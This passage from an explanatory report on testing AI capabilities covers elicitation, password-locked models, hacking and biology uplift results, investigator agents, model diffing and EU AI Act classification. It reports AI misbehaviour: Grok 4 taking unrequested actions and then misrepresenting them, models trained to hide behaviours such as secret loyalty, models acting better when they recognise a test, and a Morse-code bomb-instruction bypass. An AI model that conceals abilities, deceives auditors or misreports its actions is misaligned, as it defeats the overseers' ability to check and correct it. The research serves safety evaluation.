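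Testers therefore have to decide whose efforts to imitate. AISI uses elicitation to represent different kinds of attacker, who vary in their skill with these techniques, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford.

Careless work can make a technique look better or worse than it is. AISI's checklist for researchers includes establishing a proper baseline, choosing a specific type of analysis and running a pilot study. It also requires them to prevent data leakage, where test answers get into the material they use to tune the model or its prompts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes guidelines on approximating an agent's full potential and checking that an evaluation is valid.

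AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft, even with a checklist, and warns that methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. Testers who reuse last year's best prompts on a new model may miss much of what it can do.

### Why a low score proves little

A score may stop rising because the model has reached its limit or because the testers have run out of ideas, money or hard questions. The testers usually can't tell which, so their best result is a lower bound on what the model can do. If the model writes a working attack under one of twenty set-ups, it can write that attack even if it fails under the other nineteen, but failing under all twenty doesn't show that it can't, because it might succeed under another set-up.

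*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if it would exhibit it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the ability. For example, to test whether a model can translate French words, a tester may ask it to imitate a professional translator but may not paste in a French dictionary. To show that a model does not possess a capability, a tester would have to rule out every reasonable prompt, including those nobody has thought of.

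Unusual prompts sometimes draw out harmful abilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code. People discovered this only after the system's release. The paper concludes that testers cannot yet show that a model lacks a particular harmful ability.

Finding enough hard tasks has become a practical problem. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* summarises a model's performance across many tasks as a time horizon. METR estimates how long a human expert would take over each task, then fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the model's successes and failures. The time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%. If a model completes nearly every task in a set, there are few failures to fit the curve to, and the true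 horizon could lie far beyond the longest task. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' capabilities in AI research and development were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

A lower bound also depends on the successes being genuine. If a model saw the answers during training, it may reproduce them without being able to solve similar problems, and the score will be too high.

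### Models that hide an ability behind a password

Testers usually can't measure how much of a model's ability they have failed to draw out, because nobody knows what the model can do. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this by hiding an ability themselves. They trained small open models, most with seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, the models answered as well as they could. The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password. Because they knew the score with the password, they could measure how much of the ability each method recovered.

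They did this on 3,837 programming problems, 12,500 mathematics problems, 3,726 exercises in explaining what was wrong with a piece of code, and 15,439 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. For each kind of task, they kept a fifth of the problems for the final measurement.

Fine-tuning on good worked examples was very effective. On tasks with long answers, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples were not much better than four. The multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, perhaps because each one-letter answer gave the model so little to learn from. The exception was explaining faulty code, where the score stayed well below the known ceiling.

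Examples from one branch of mathematics usually restored the model's ability in the others too, even when Greenblatt and colleagues had given each branch its own password. Examples from a subject in which the model had never hidden its ability were much less effective. This suggests that a few harmless examples from the same field may be enough to draw out a dangerous ability, but that examples from a different field may not.

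When the researchers fine-tuned on poor examples, answers from the weaker model Llama 7B, performance rose above Llama 7B's own level but often stayed far below the ceiling, and adding examples did not close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this result weakens the conclusions Anthropic could draw from its 2024 tests of Claude 3, in which it fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

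The researchers tried reinforcement learning for cases where testers have no good examples but can recognise a correct answer. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, a checker marked them, and the best 64 became training examples for the next round. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining faulty code. It did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating such a weak model that it hardly ever produced a correct solution, so there was almost nothing to reward.

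The experiment is encouraging for abilities that people can demonstrate or a computer can check. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that elicitation may be unreliable when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people providing the examples. The ability to exploit software is fairly easy to test even then, because an exploit either works or fails. A plan for a biological weapon is harder and more dangerous to check.

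Real hidden abilities may also be harder to recover than these were. A password is a simple switch, and the researchers had trained the good behaviour into the model shortly before hiding it. In a separate toy experiment, tiny models that had learned to hide an ability from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to unlock as those that had learned to hide it only afterwards. The researchers did not study models that a developer had deliberately made resistant to fine-tuning. Outside testers who can only send prompts to a model could not use these methods.

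### Gains after training

Password-locked models contain an ability that a prompt can draw out. Users may also add something new to a model after its release, such as a tool or a better scaffold, and raise its performance beyond anything the testers saw. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad attempt to measure these gains in a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If enhancing a model trained with an amount of computation *C* makes it perform as well as an unenhanced model trained with *C′*, the compute-equivalent gain is *C′*/*C*.

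One case in the survey by Davidson and colleagues was Toolformer, a fairly small model that its developers had fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outperformed GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. On those tests, the fine-tuning was therefore equivalent to increasing training computation more than 20-fold, and it used about 0.1% as much computation as the original training. Most of the enhancements in the survey were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase on some benchmark. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate, but thought the estimates together gave a fair idea of the typical benefit.

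Those figures are now mainly of historical interest because developers have since built step-by-step reasoning and tool use into the models. A tester who adds them today may not see another fivefold gain. AISI still cites improvements equivalent to five to twenty times more training computation when it explains why elicitation matters.

The practical advice is less dated. Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer", in which a developer introduces protective measures before the measured capability reaches the dangerous level. METR has outlined research that could help developers set a safety margin to allow for later enhancements. The right size for the margin depends on which enhancements users will invent, and a developer that makes a model's weights public can't withdraw the model if the margin proves too small.

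### What testers found in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic published its hacking tests of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day it announced the model. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a simple scaffold. They put the model in an isolated environment with a program and its source code, and gave it a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a security flaw. To avoid duplicating work, they assigned each copy of the model a different file, starting with the files most likely to contain flaws. A final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

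The tests concentrated on previously unreported flaws, which the model could not have memorised from its training data. In about a month, it found and exploited such flaws in every major operating system and every major web browser. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an attack overnight and had a complete, working one by morning.

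The comparison with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, was striking:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser | 2, in several hundred attempts | 181, when Anthropic repeated the experiment |
| Complete control of a program, in about 7,000 runs on open-source software | 0 | 10 |
| Average steps completed in AISI's 32-step simulated attack | 16 | 22 |

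Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to have these abilities, which they attribute to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. They note that the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws. A month earlier, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. A list of functions based on the company's training goals would have omitted exploitation, and one based on its tests in March would have included it as a minor concern. Anthropic noticed the change because it already had tests for this ability and ran them again.

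Anthropic decided not to make the model generally available and offered it to selected organisations for defensive work. The company said its scaling policy did not require this decision.

AISI, the UK institute, ran separate tests. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level exercises in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete any exercise at that level before April 2025. The institute also tested the model on its simulated company network, "The Last Ones". It estimates that a human would need 20 hours to carry out the full attack on this network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

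These results are lower bounds too. AISI let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens, and performance was still rising at that limit, so the institute expected a larger budget to produce better scores. It also reported that the model could not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems that come before the equipment. The institute did not conclude from this that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. By June, it had reported that the version released to Anthropic's partners completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. A safety analyst who took the first failure as evidence of inability would have had to correct the list within about two months.

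In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to exploit flaws, and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. Some commentators had seen little difference between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI attributed this partly to tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and partly to benchmarks on which both models were already close to the maximum score. Newer benchmarks on which scores were not yet near the maximum showed a large gap.

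The evidence was less clear on finding flaws than on exploiting them. Reports of serious vulnerabilities at 21 large organisations rose to 262% above their 2025 baseline in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and Epoch AI could not rule out that earlier models would have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited networking software that other AI tools had already scanned. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better.

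"Hacking" is therefore too coarse an entry for a list of functions. Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate functions, and the evidence for a sudden change is strong only for exploitation. The strength of the defences also matters. AISI's simulations had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-protected company. The people using the model matter too, although accounts differ on how much. Carlini and colleagues describe attacks that needed no human help after the opening prompt, while Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) suggests that results may depend less on autonomous hacking than on how well people direct and check the models.

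### When people use the model

Elicitation is designed to find a model's best performance. This is cautious when the harm comes from the model succeeding, since a determined attacker will also look for its best performance, but incautious when people rely on the model and the harm comes from it failing. For example, a chatbot that can detect a dangerous dose under ideal conditions may still miss one when a pharmacist types only half the prescription.

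Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured this gap. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a patient in each scenario should consider. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant an internet search or their own knowledge. Each group provided 600 responses.

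The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, without a person in between:

| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Named a relevant condition, in conversation with a participant | Chose the right course of action, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming at least one relevant condition.

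Most of the models' ability was lost in two places. The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when working alone, but only about 69% of the time in conversation. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out important information, and the person supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those. The rate then halved between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which about a third were correct, and people were hardly better than chance at picking the correct ones.

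Small differences in wording could also have serious consequences. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues checked whether cheaper tests would have revealed the problem. They scored the models on 236 medical examination questions about the same conditions. The models usually passed, but in several cases a model scored above 80% where the people using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model acting as the patient. These simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their results correlated only weakly with the humans' results.

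All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, so the percentages could well have changed. The comparison still shows that the model and the function need separate tests. For the syringe pump, the analyst listed the nurse's entry of the prescribed rate as a separate function. "Describe the symptoms" and "choose among the suggestions" should be listed separately too, and nobody can test them by examining the model alone.

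### Novices in the laboratory

Researchers have found a similar gap where the concern is misuse. The relevant measure is uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using a model compared with the resources already available. A model that answers every question about a dangerous procedure provides little uplift if the same answers are easy to find online, or if the difficult part is manual skill.

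*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

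Only 5.2% of people with models and 6.6% of those without finished the core sequence of tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. Because so few people succeeded, the estimate of any effect was imprecise, with a confidence interval ranging from a large reduction to more than a doubling.

Other measurements gave some support for a modest benefit. The group with AI access had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people in that group than in the other reached the step. Using a statistical model that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They fitted this model after the trial, so it carries less weight than the main comparison, which they had registered in advance. Participants in both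 groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Novices gained much more on biology problems they could solve at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and on many tests brought them close to or above the level of human experts. The two results are compatible because answering a question and carrying out a procedure are different functions. An analyst who used the computer-based score to rate the laboratory function would have overestimated the danger, at least for models from mid-2025.

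The models have improved since. In an Anthropic trial, biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a difficult virology procedure. Those who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors out of a possible 18, compared with 6.6 for those who used Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete plan, and Anthropic stresses that even a perfect one would be hard to carry out. It adds that the real risk also depends on practical laboratory knowledge, operational constraints and the difficulty of obtaining materials, which remain hard to quantify.

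Anthropic also asked more than a dozen experts to judge how much the model would help someone plan a biological attack. Several independently concluded that it helps most with the subjects the user knows least about. One expert cautioned that it may seem this way partly because errors are hard to notice outside one's own field. Participants in the medical study had the same difficulty when choosing among a chatbot's suggestions.

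### Tests for functions that someone has named

A high score shows that a model can do something under test conditions. To judge whether harm will follow, an analyst also has to know who can access the model, what permissions it has, what defences are in place, and how likely the model is to attempt the behaviour (its propensity). *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats propensity as a separate thing to assess and describes the science of measuring it as still in its early stages. Developers who use capability scores as thresholds for extra safeguards are making assumptions about all these factors, even if they don't state them.

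Every experiment described here also began with a function that somebody had already thought of. METR's (2024) example protocol for testing whether models can act autonomously lists harms that it "would not catch", including giving technical advice to someone creating a pandemic, producing convincing deepfakes and perpetuating stereotypes. METR considers these risks important and recommends separate evaluations for them. Better elicitation would not add them to the protocol, because more attempts and better prompts only raise the score on the task that the testers chose. If nobody had thought to ask how people use a chatbot to decide whether a headache is an emergency, there would be no score for that function, and finding it would take a search that does not start from a named task.

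## Searching for capabilities nobody thought to test

The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities tell analysts to search the hardware literature for "hidden" functions missing from their lists. No such literature exists for a general-purpose model, so researchers search the model itself, usually using a second model to generate tasks or questions, or to compare answers.

### One model invents tasks for another

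In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) call the searching model the scientist and the model under test the subject. The scientist writes "task families", which are short Python programs that contain several versions of a task, instructions for the subject and a way to score the answers. In one family, for example, the subject might have to rotate a different grid of numbers in each version. An exact check scores tasks that have a single right answer, and GPT-4o judges the rest.

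The procedure starts with an archive of trivial families, such as repeating a greeting, and runs in a loop:

1. The scientist sees a random sample of the archive.
2. It proposes a new family, writes the code, looks for mistakes and adjusts the difficulty according to how easily the subject copes.
3. The program finds the most similar families already in the archive, and the scientist discards the proposal unless it is "interestingly new" compared with them.
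4. The subject attempts the tasks several times. The program records a capability if the subject consistently succeeds and a failure mode if it consistently fails.

At the end, a clustering program groups the tasks, and the scientist writes a report that picks out the surprising results in each group.

GPT-4o served as both scientist and subject, and in 5,000 rounds it produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, including puzzles, debugging and interpreting legal texts. Each task cost about ten cents. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to do three arithmetic operations in a row.

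Lu and colleagues asked people to check the results, and the participants considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Their verdicts on GPT-4o's answers agreed fairly well with the automatic scores (F1 = 0.86, where 1 means the automatic scoring accepts exactly the answers that people accept). The automatic scoring was slightly too generous, and it agreed with people less often on the tasks they found very difficult. That is a drawback for safety work because a dangerous new ability is likely to show up on difficult tasks.

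The search did not exhaust what GPT-4o could do. After 5,000 rounds, about 20% of the scientist's proposals were still new. When Lu and colleagues made Claude 3.5 Sonnet the scientist and kept GPT-4o as the subject, they got 2,873 tasks in 46 groups. Some were in areas that GPT-4o had not explored as scientist, such as designing a language for a species that communicates by echolocation. A model searching for its own capabilities may never propose a task that it could do well, so Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientists.

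Other search tools also differ in what they find. *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (2026) describes two test generators that found 24 new failures in data-analysis agents, none of which were found by both. The lack of overlap was partly by design, because one generator wrote ordinary business queries and the other wrote attacks.

Automated Capability Discovery therefore produces candidates for a list of functions, and an analyst still has to supply the setting and the severity.

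### Agents that question a model

Lu and colleagues tested single exchanges, but some behaviour, such as giving in to a user who keeps insisting, appears only in longer conversations. Investigator agents are language models that question another model over many turns and follow up on suspicious answers.

Anthropic released an open-source tool of this kind, Petri, in October 2025. A researcher writes a "seed", a short description of a situation to explore. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates any tools, and a judge model scores the conversation for traits such as deception. *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the library to 181 seeds. Anthropic ran every seed on each tested model with two auditors, and three judges scored each conversation. Grok 4 stood out because it repeatedly took actions nobody had asked for and then misrepresented them when questioned.

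The scores are useful for comparing models but don't measure how often a model would deceive people in ordinary use. They depend on how many of the seeds could provoke the behaviour, a number Anthropic describes as largely arbitrary.

Researchers need models whose hidden behaviours they already know to measure how much an investigator misses. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to disclose it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

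| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus conversations from the first version of Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a second model that wrote varied openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |

Even the best set-up, allowed ten guesses, missed the hidden behaviour in about two out of five runs. Petri's conversations made some behaviours easier to identify and others harder. With them, the investigator identified undue deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but its successes on a behaviour concerning animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute Petri's limited effect to its default seeds, which mostly described opportunities for serious sabotage.

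Success also depended on how the hidden behaviour had been trained into the models. The best tool reached 86.6% on one group of models trained on documents describing the behaviour. It helped much less with models trained on examples of the behaviour, especially after stronger training not to disclose it. Nobody knows which group a real model with an accidental fault would resemble, so these percentages can't be used as a detection rate for real audits.

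Models can also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Anthropic tried to reduce this in Petri 2.0 by rewriting seeds and adding a classifier that has the auditor redo implausible messages. Together, these changes reduced the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%. But they also placed opportunities for misbehaviour later in the conversation and among more mundane material, where some models overlooked them. A lower score for taking unprompted action therefore did not necessarily mean that a model was safer.

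Petri 3.0 appeared in May 2026, when Anthropic transferred the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. An add-on to the new version, Dish, can run tests with the model's real system prompt (its standing instructions) and the real software around it. Anthropic also integrated Petri with Bloom, a tool for studying one behaviour in depth.

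Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) is useful after a search has found something. It works in four stages. One agent interprets the researcher's description of a behaviour, another invents scenarios that might provoke it, a third acts them out with the target model, and a judge scores the results. Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on ten models they had instructed to behave oddly, and it distinguished nine from the same models without the instructions. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did just as much. The best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 conversations. The results depended heavily on which model acted out the scenarios. For one quirk, growing steadily more peppy, the instructed and ordinary models differed by about six points on a ten-point scale when Claude Opus 4.1 acted out the scenarios, but by one point when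 GPT-5 did.

### How many discoveries are real

Investigators can also report patterns that don't exist. An agent that asks for five pictures of cats and gets four orange ones may conclude that the model favours orange cats, when another hundred pictures would show no such preference. The false discovery rate is the expected proportion of reported patterns that are false.

Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, measured the false discovery rate of several search methods, including an investigator agent that kept a research log. The questions were deliberately modest, such as when a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, or when it draws disproportionately many right-handed people. The researchers tested each reported pattern on 100 new queries. False discovery rates ranged from about 0.4 to 0.95, so even with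 the best method, about two in five reported patterns were false.

Their remedy is to use half the queries for the search and the other half to test what it found. They express the evidence for each pattern as an e-value, which works like the payout of a $1 bet against the claim that there is no pattern. The odds are set so that the bet makes no profit on average if the claim is true, so a large payout is evidence that the pattern is real. If the search proposes *K* patterns and the tester will accept a false discovery rate of *α*, the tester keeps the largest group of *k* patterns in which every e-value is at least *K*/(*αk*). With 20 proposed patterns and a target rate of 10%, a pattern kept on its own needs an e-value of at least 200, while each pattern in a group of ten needs at least 20.

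This brought the false discovery rate down to around the target but lost 36% of the true discoveries on average. Part of the loss comes from having to fix *K* in advance. A tester who allows for 100 patterns but examines only 20 has applied a standard five times stricter than necessary. Madras and colleagues designed a method, DISCO, that counts the patterns afterwards and restricts the search so that the guarantee still holds. It found more true patterns than the other methods with the same target.

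### Comparing a model with its predecessor

Searching a whole model is a large task, but a developer who has already studied the previous version can focus on what has changed. Researchers call this model diffing, after the "diff" that shows programmers which lines of code differ between two versions.

The simplest method needs only the models' answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. A language model described how each pair of answers differed, and a program grouped similar descriptions into hypotheses, which the researchers tested on 500 other prompts. The method revealed undocumented changes in a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, including a rise from 0.7% to 13.9% in the share of answers containing tables.

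The method also worked on a model that other researchers had trained to give risky financial advice. The resulting hypothesis, that the model gave harmful advice, was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of the test prompts. The method missed another model's hidden assumption that its user was a woman. Few of the prompts were likely to bring out this assumption, and the model never stated it in its answers. Kempf and colleagues point out that comparing outputs can't reveal a difference that doesn't appear in them.

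Google DeepMind's interpretability team let an agent choose its own prompts so that it could pursue rare differences between two models. It reported few false differences when the models were identical. It missed the assumption about the user's gender but found other real differences, such as shorter answers. The team ran the agent 50 times on each of three pairs of Gemini models and published the three most interesting findings for each pair. Most had no obvious bearing on safety. For instance, Gemini 3 Flash kept naming the heroes of its stories "Elias Thorne". The one finding that mattered for safety was that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite sometimes complied with unsafe requests that its predecessor had always refused.

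Novelty is therefore a poor guide to danger, so someone has to decide which findings are dangerous. *Hodoscope* (2026), a tool for finding actions that are more common in one group of AI agents' runs than in others, leaves that decision to people because many distinctive patterns are legitimate differences in strategy. A comparison can also miss a danger that both versions share, such as accepting tenfold overdoses.

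Researchers with access to the internals of two models can look for differences that don't show in their answers. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained a program to break down the internal activity of two models into features, or recurring patterns, with some features reserved for each model. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, they found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Turning it up or down changed how much the model censored itself on sensitive topics. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, they found a feature that controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text.

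On artificial data with known differences, Jiralerspong and Bricken's method found more of those differences than the standard version did, but it usually raised more false alarms. They argue that this trade-off is worthwhile in a safety audit, where missing something is worse than checking too much. That is reasonable for a first list of candidates, provided that somebody then tests them as strictly as Madras and colleagues propose.

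### Failures too rare to appear in a test

A search may miss a failure simply because it is rare. Suppose a model fails on a proportion *p* of requests, and testers run *n* independent tests. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence, they set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

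Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

If a model completes 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion requests would produce about 300,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the tests can't show that. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million requests would take about three million tests without a failure. The tests also have to be independent, so asking 100 questions 100 times each doesn't count as 10,000 tests, and they have to resemble the requests the model will receive.

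A model's answers vary, so a question that gets a harmless answer on the first attempt may get a harmful one on the thousandth. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gets more information from each test by estimating the probability of a harmful answer to each question, even when none has appeared. It also studies how the highest of these probabilities rise as the set of questions grows.

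A question that produces the harmful answer with probability *p* gets a score of −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the highest score among *n* questions should rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of *n*. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger *n*.

Suppose, for example, that the worst question in 100 has a one in 10,000 chance of producing instructions for a poison, and the worst in 1,000 has a one in 1,000 chance. As powers of ten, these probabilities are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the exponent has shrunk to three quarters of what it was. On a straight line, the exponent shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in questions. The worst question in 10,000 then has a probability of 10⁻²·²⁵, or 0.6%, and the worst in 100,000 about 2%. Someone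 who found that last question could get the instructions by asking it a few dozen times.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Some misses were much larger, since the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a model look safer than it is. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions.

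In a smaller, more realistic trial, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. Their predictions of whether the worst question would succeed in more than half of attempts were correct 75% of the time.

A model can be risky even if no single request is especially likely to produce a harmful answer. If each of 100,000 requests has a one in 100,000 chance of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. For this reason, Jones and colleagues also forecast the combined risk across all requests. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 20 when they started from 1,000 questions.

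These forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of questions, but going from 1,000 tests to a billion requests is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues also drew the test questions and the later ones from the same source, whereas real attackers change their questions when the first ones fail, and ordinary users find new purposes for a model as it improves. Developers can take test questions from records of earlier use, as Jones and colleagues suggest, but those records can't contain uses that people invent after the new model is released.

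## Defining the system by its permitted uses

Developers and regulators can decide in advance what a model is for, instead of searching for everything it can do. Use-case enumeration starts from that decision and analyzes only those uses. A syringe pump's manual states its purpose in a sentence or two, but for a general-purpose model, someone has to choose the purposes, write them down and find a way to hold people to them.

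### High-risk uses in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, reserves many of its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. The Act relies heavily on a system's intended purpose. *Article 3*, as reproduced with the 2026 amendments on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines this as the use the provider intends, including its specific context and conditions. The provider is the company or other body that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name. Regulators determine the intended purpose from the provider's instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation.

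The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A nurse who pastes a patient's notes into a chatbot sold for drafting letters would be an example. Such misuse does not normally make a system high-risk, but the provider of a system that is already high-risk has to manage the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as those of proper use.

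A system can be high-risk under product safety law or because its use is on a list. The first route applies to an AI system that is itself a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, but only if the law also requires an outside body to assess the product.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the meaning of "safety component", on the grounds that the old wording risked making too many systems high-risk. A component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. The regulation excludes functions that only assist users, optimise performance or add convenience. However, a component still counts as a safety component, whatever its purpose, if its failure or malfunction would endanger people or property.

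The syringe pump shows why both tests are necessary. Its blocked-line alarm qualifies because its purpose is to prevent harm. The software that drives the plunger exists to deliver morphine, but it qualifies because its failure could kill. The estimate of time until empty looks like a convenience on a surgical ward, but it would qualify under the failure test in intensive care, where a gap in the supply can be fatal.

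Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which fall into eight areas. The examples below come from the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the guide *High-risk AI systems* by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, and the wording of the annex in Statewatch's *Annex I*.

| Area | Example of a high-risk use |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in transport |
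| Education | Scoring examinations |
| Employment | Sorting job applicants' CVs |
| Essential services | Scoring credit; ranking emergency patients by urgency |
| Law enforcement | Assessing the reliability of evidence |
| Migration and borders | Processing visa applications automatically |
| Justice and democratic processes | Helping to prepare judicial decisions |

Most of these uses would not appear in a military hazard analysis, since an unfair rejection for a job causes no injury or physical damage. The Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, so its list is wider in that respect than a list of safety-significant functions. It is also cruder, because a use is either high-risk or not, with no equivalent of the military severity classes. Dose checking is absent from Annex III, although an error could kill a patient. A dose-checking tool would be high-risk only if product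 safety law treated it as a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

A listed use can still avoid the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk, for instance because the system does not materially influence a decision. The Act allows this exemption for narrow procedural tasks, improving work a person has already completed, detecting patterns in past decisions, and preparatory tasks, but not where the system profiles people.

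### How a chatbot becomes a high-risk system

Suppose a company sells a general-purpose chatbot, and a hospital's emergency department starts using it to decide which patients a doctor should see first. The Act's text and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) suggest the following order of questions:

1. **What did the company say the chatbot was for?** If its materials present the chatbot as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission's draft treats those uses as part of the intended purpose. The chatbot is then high-risk before the hospital has done anything.
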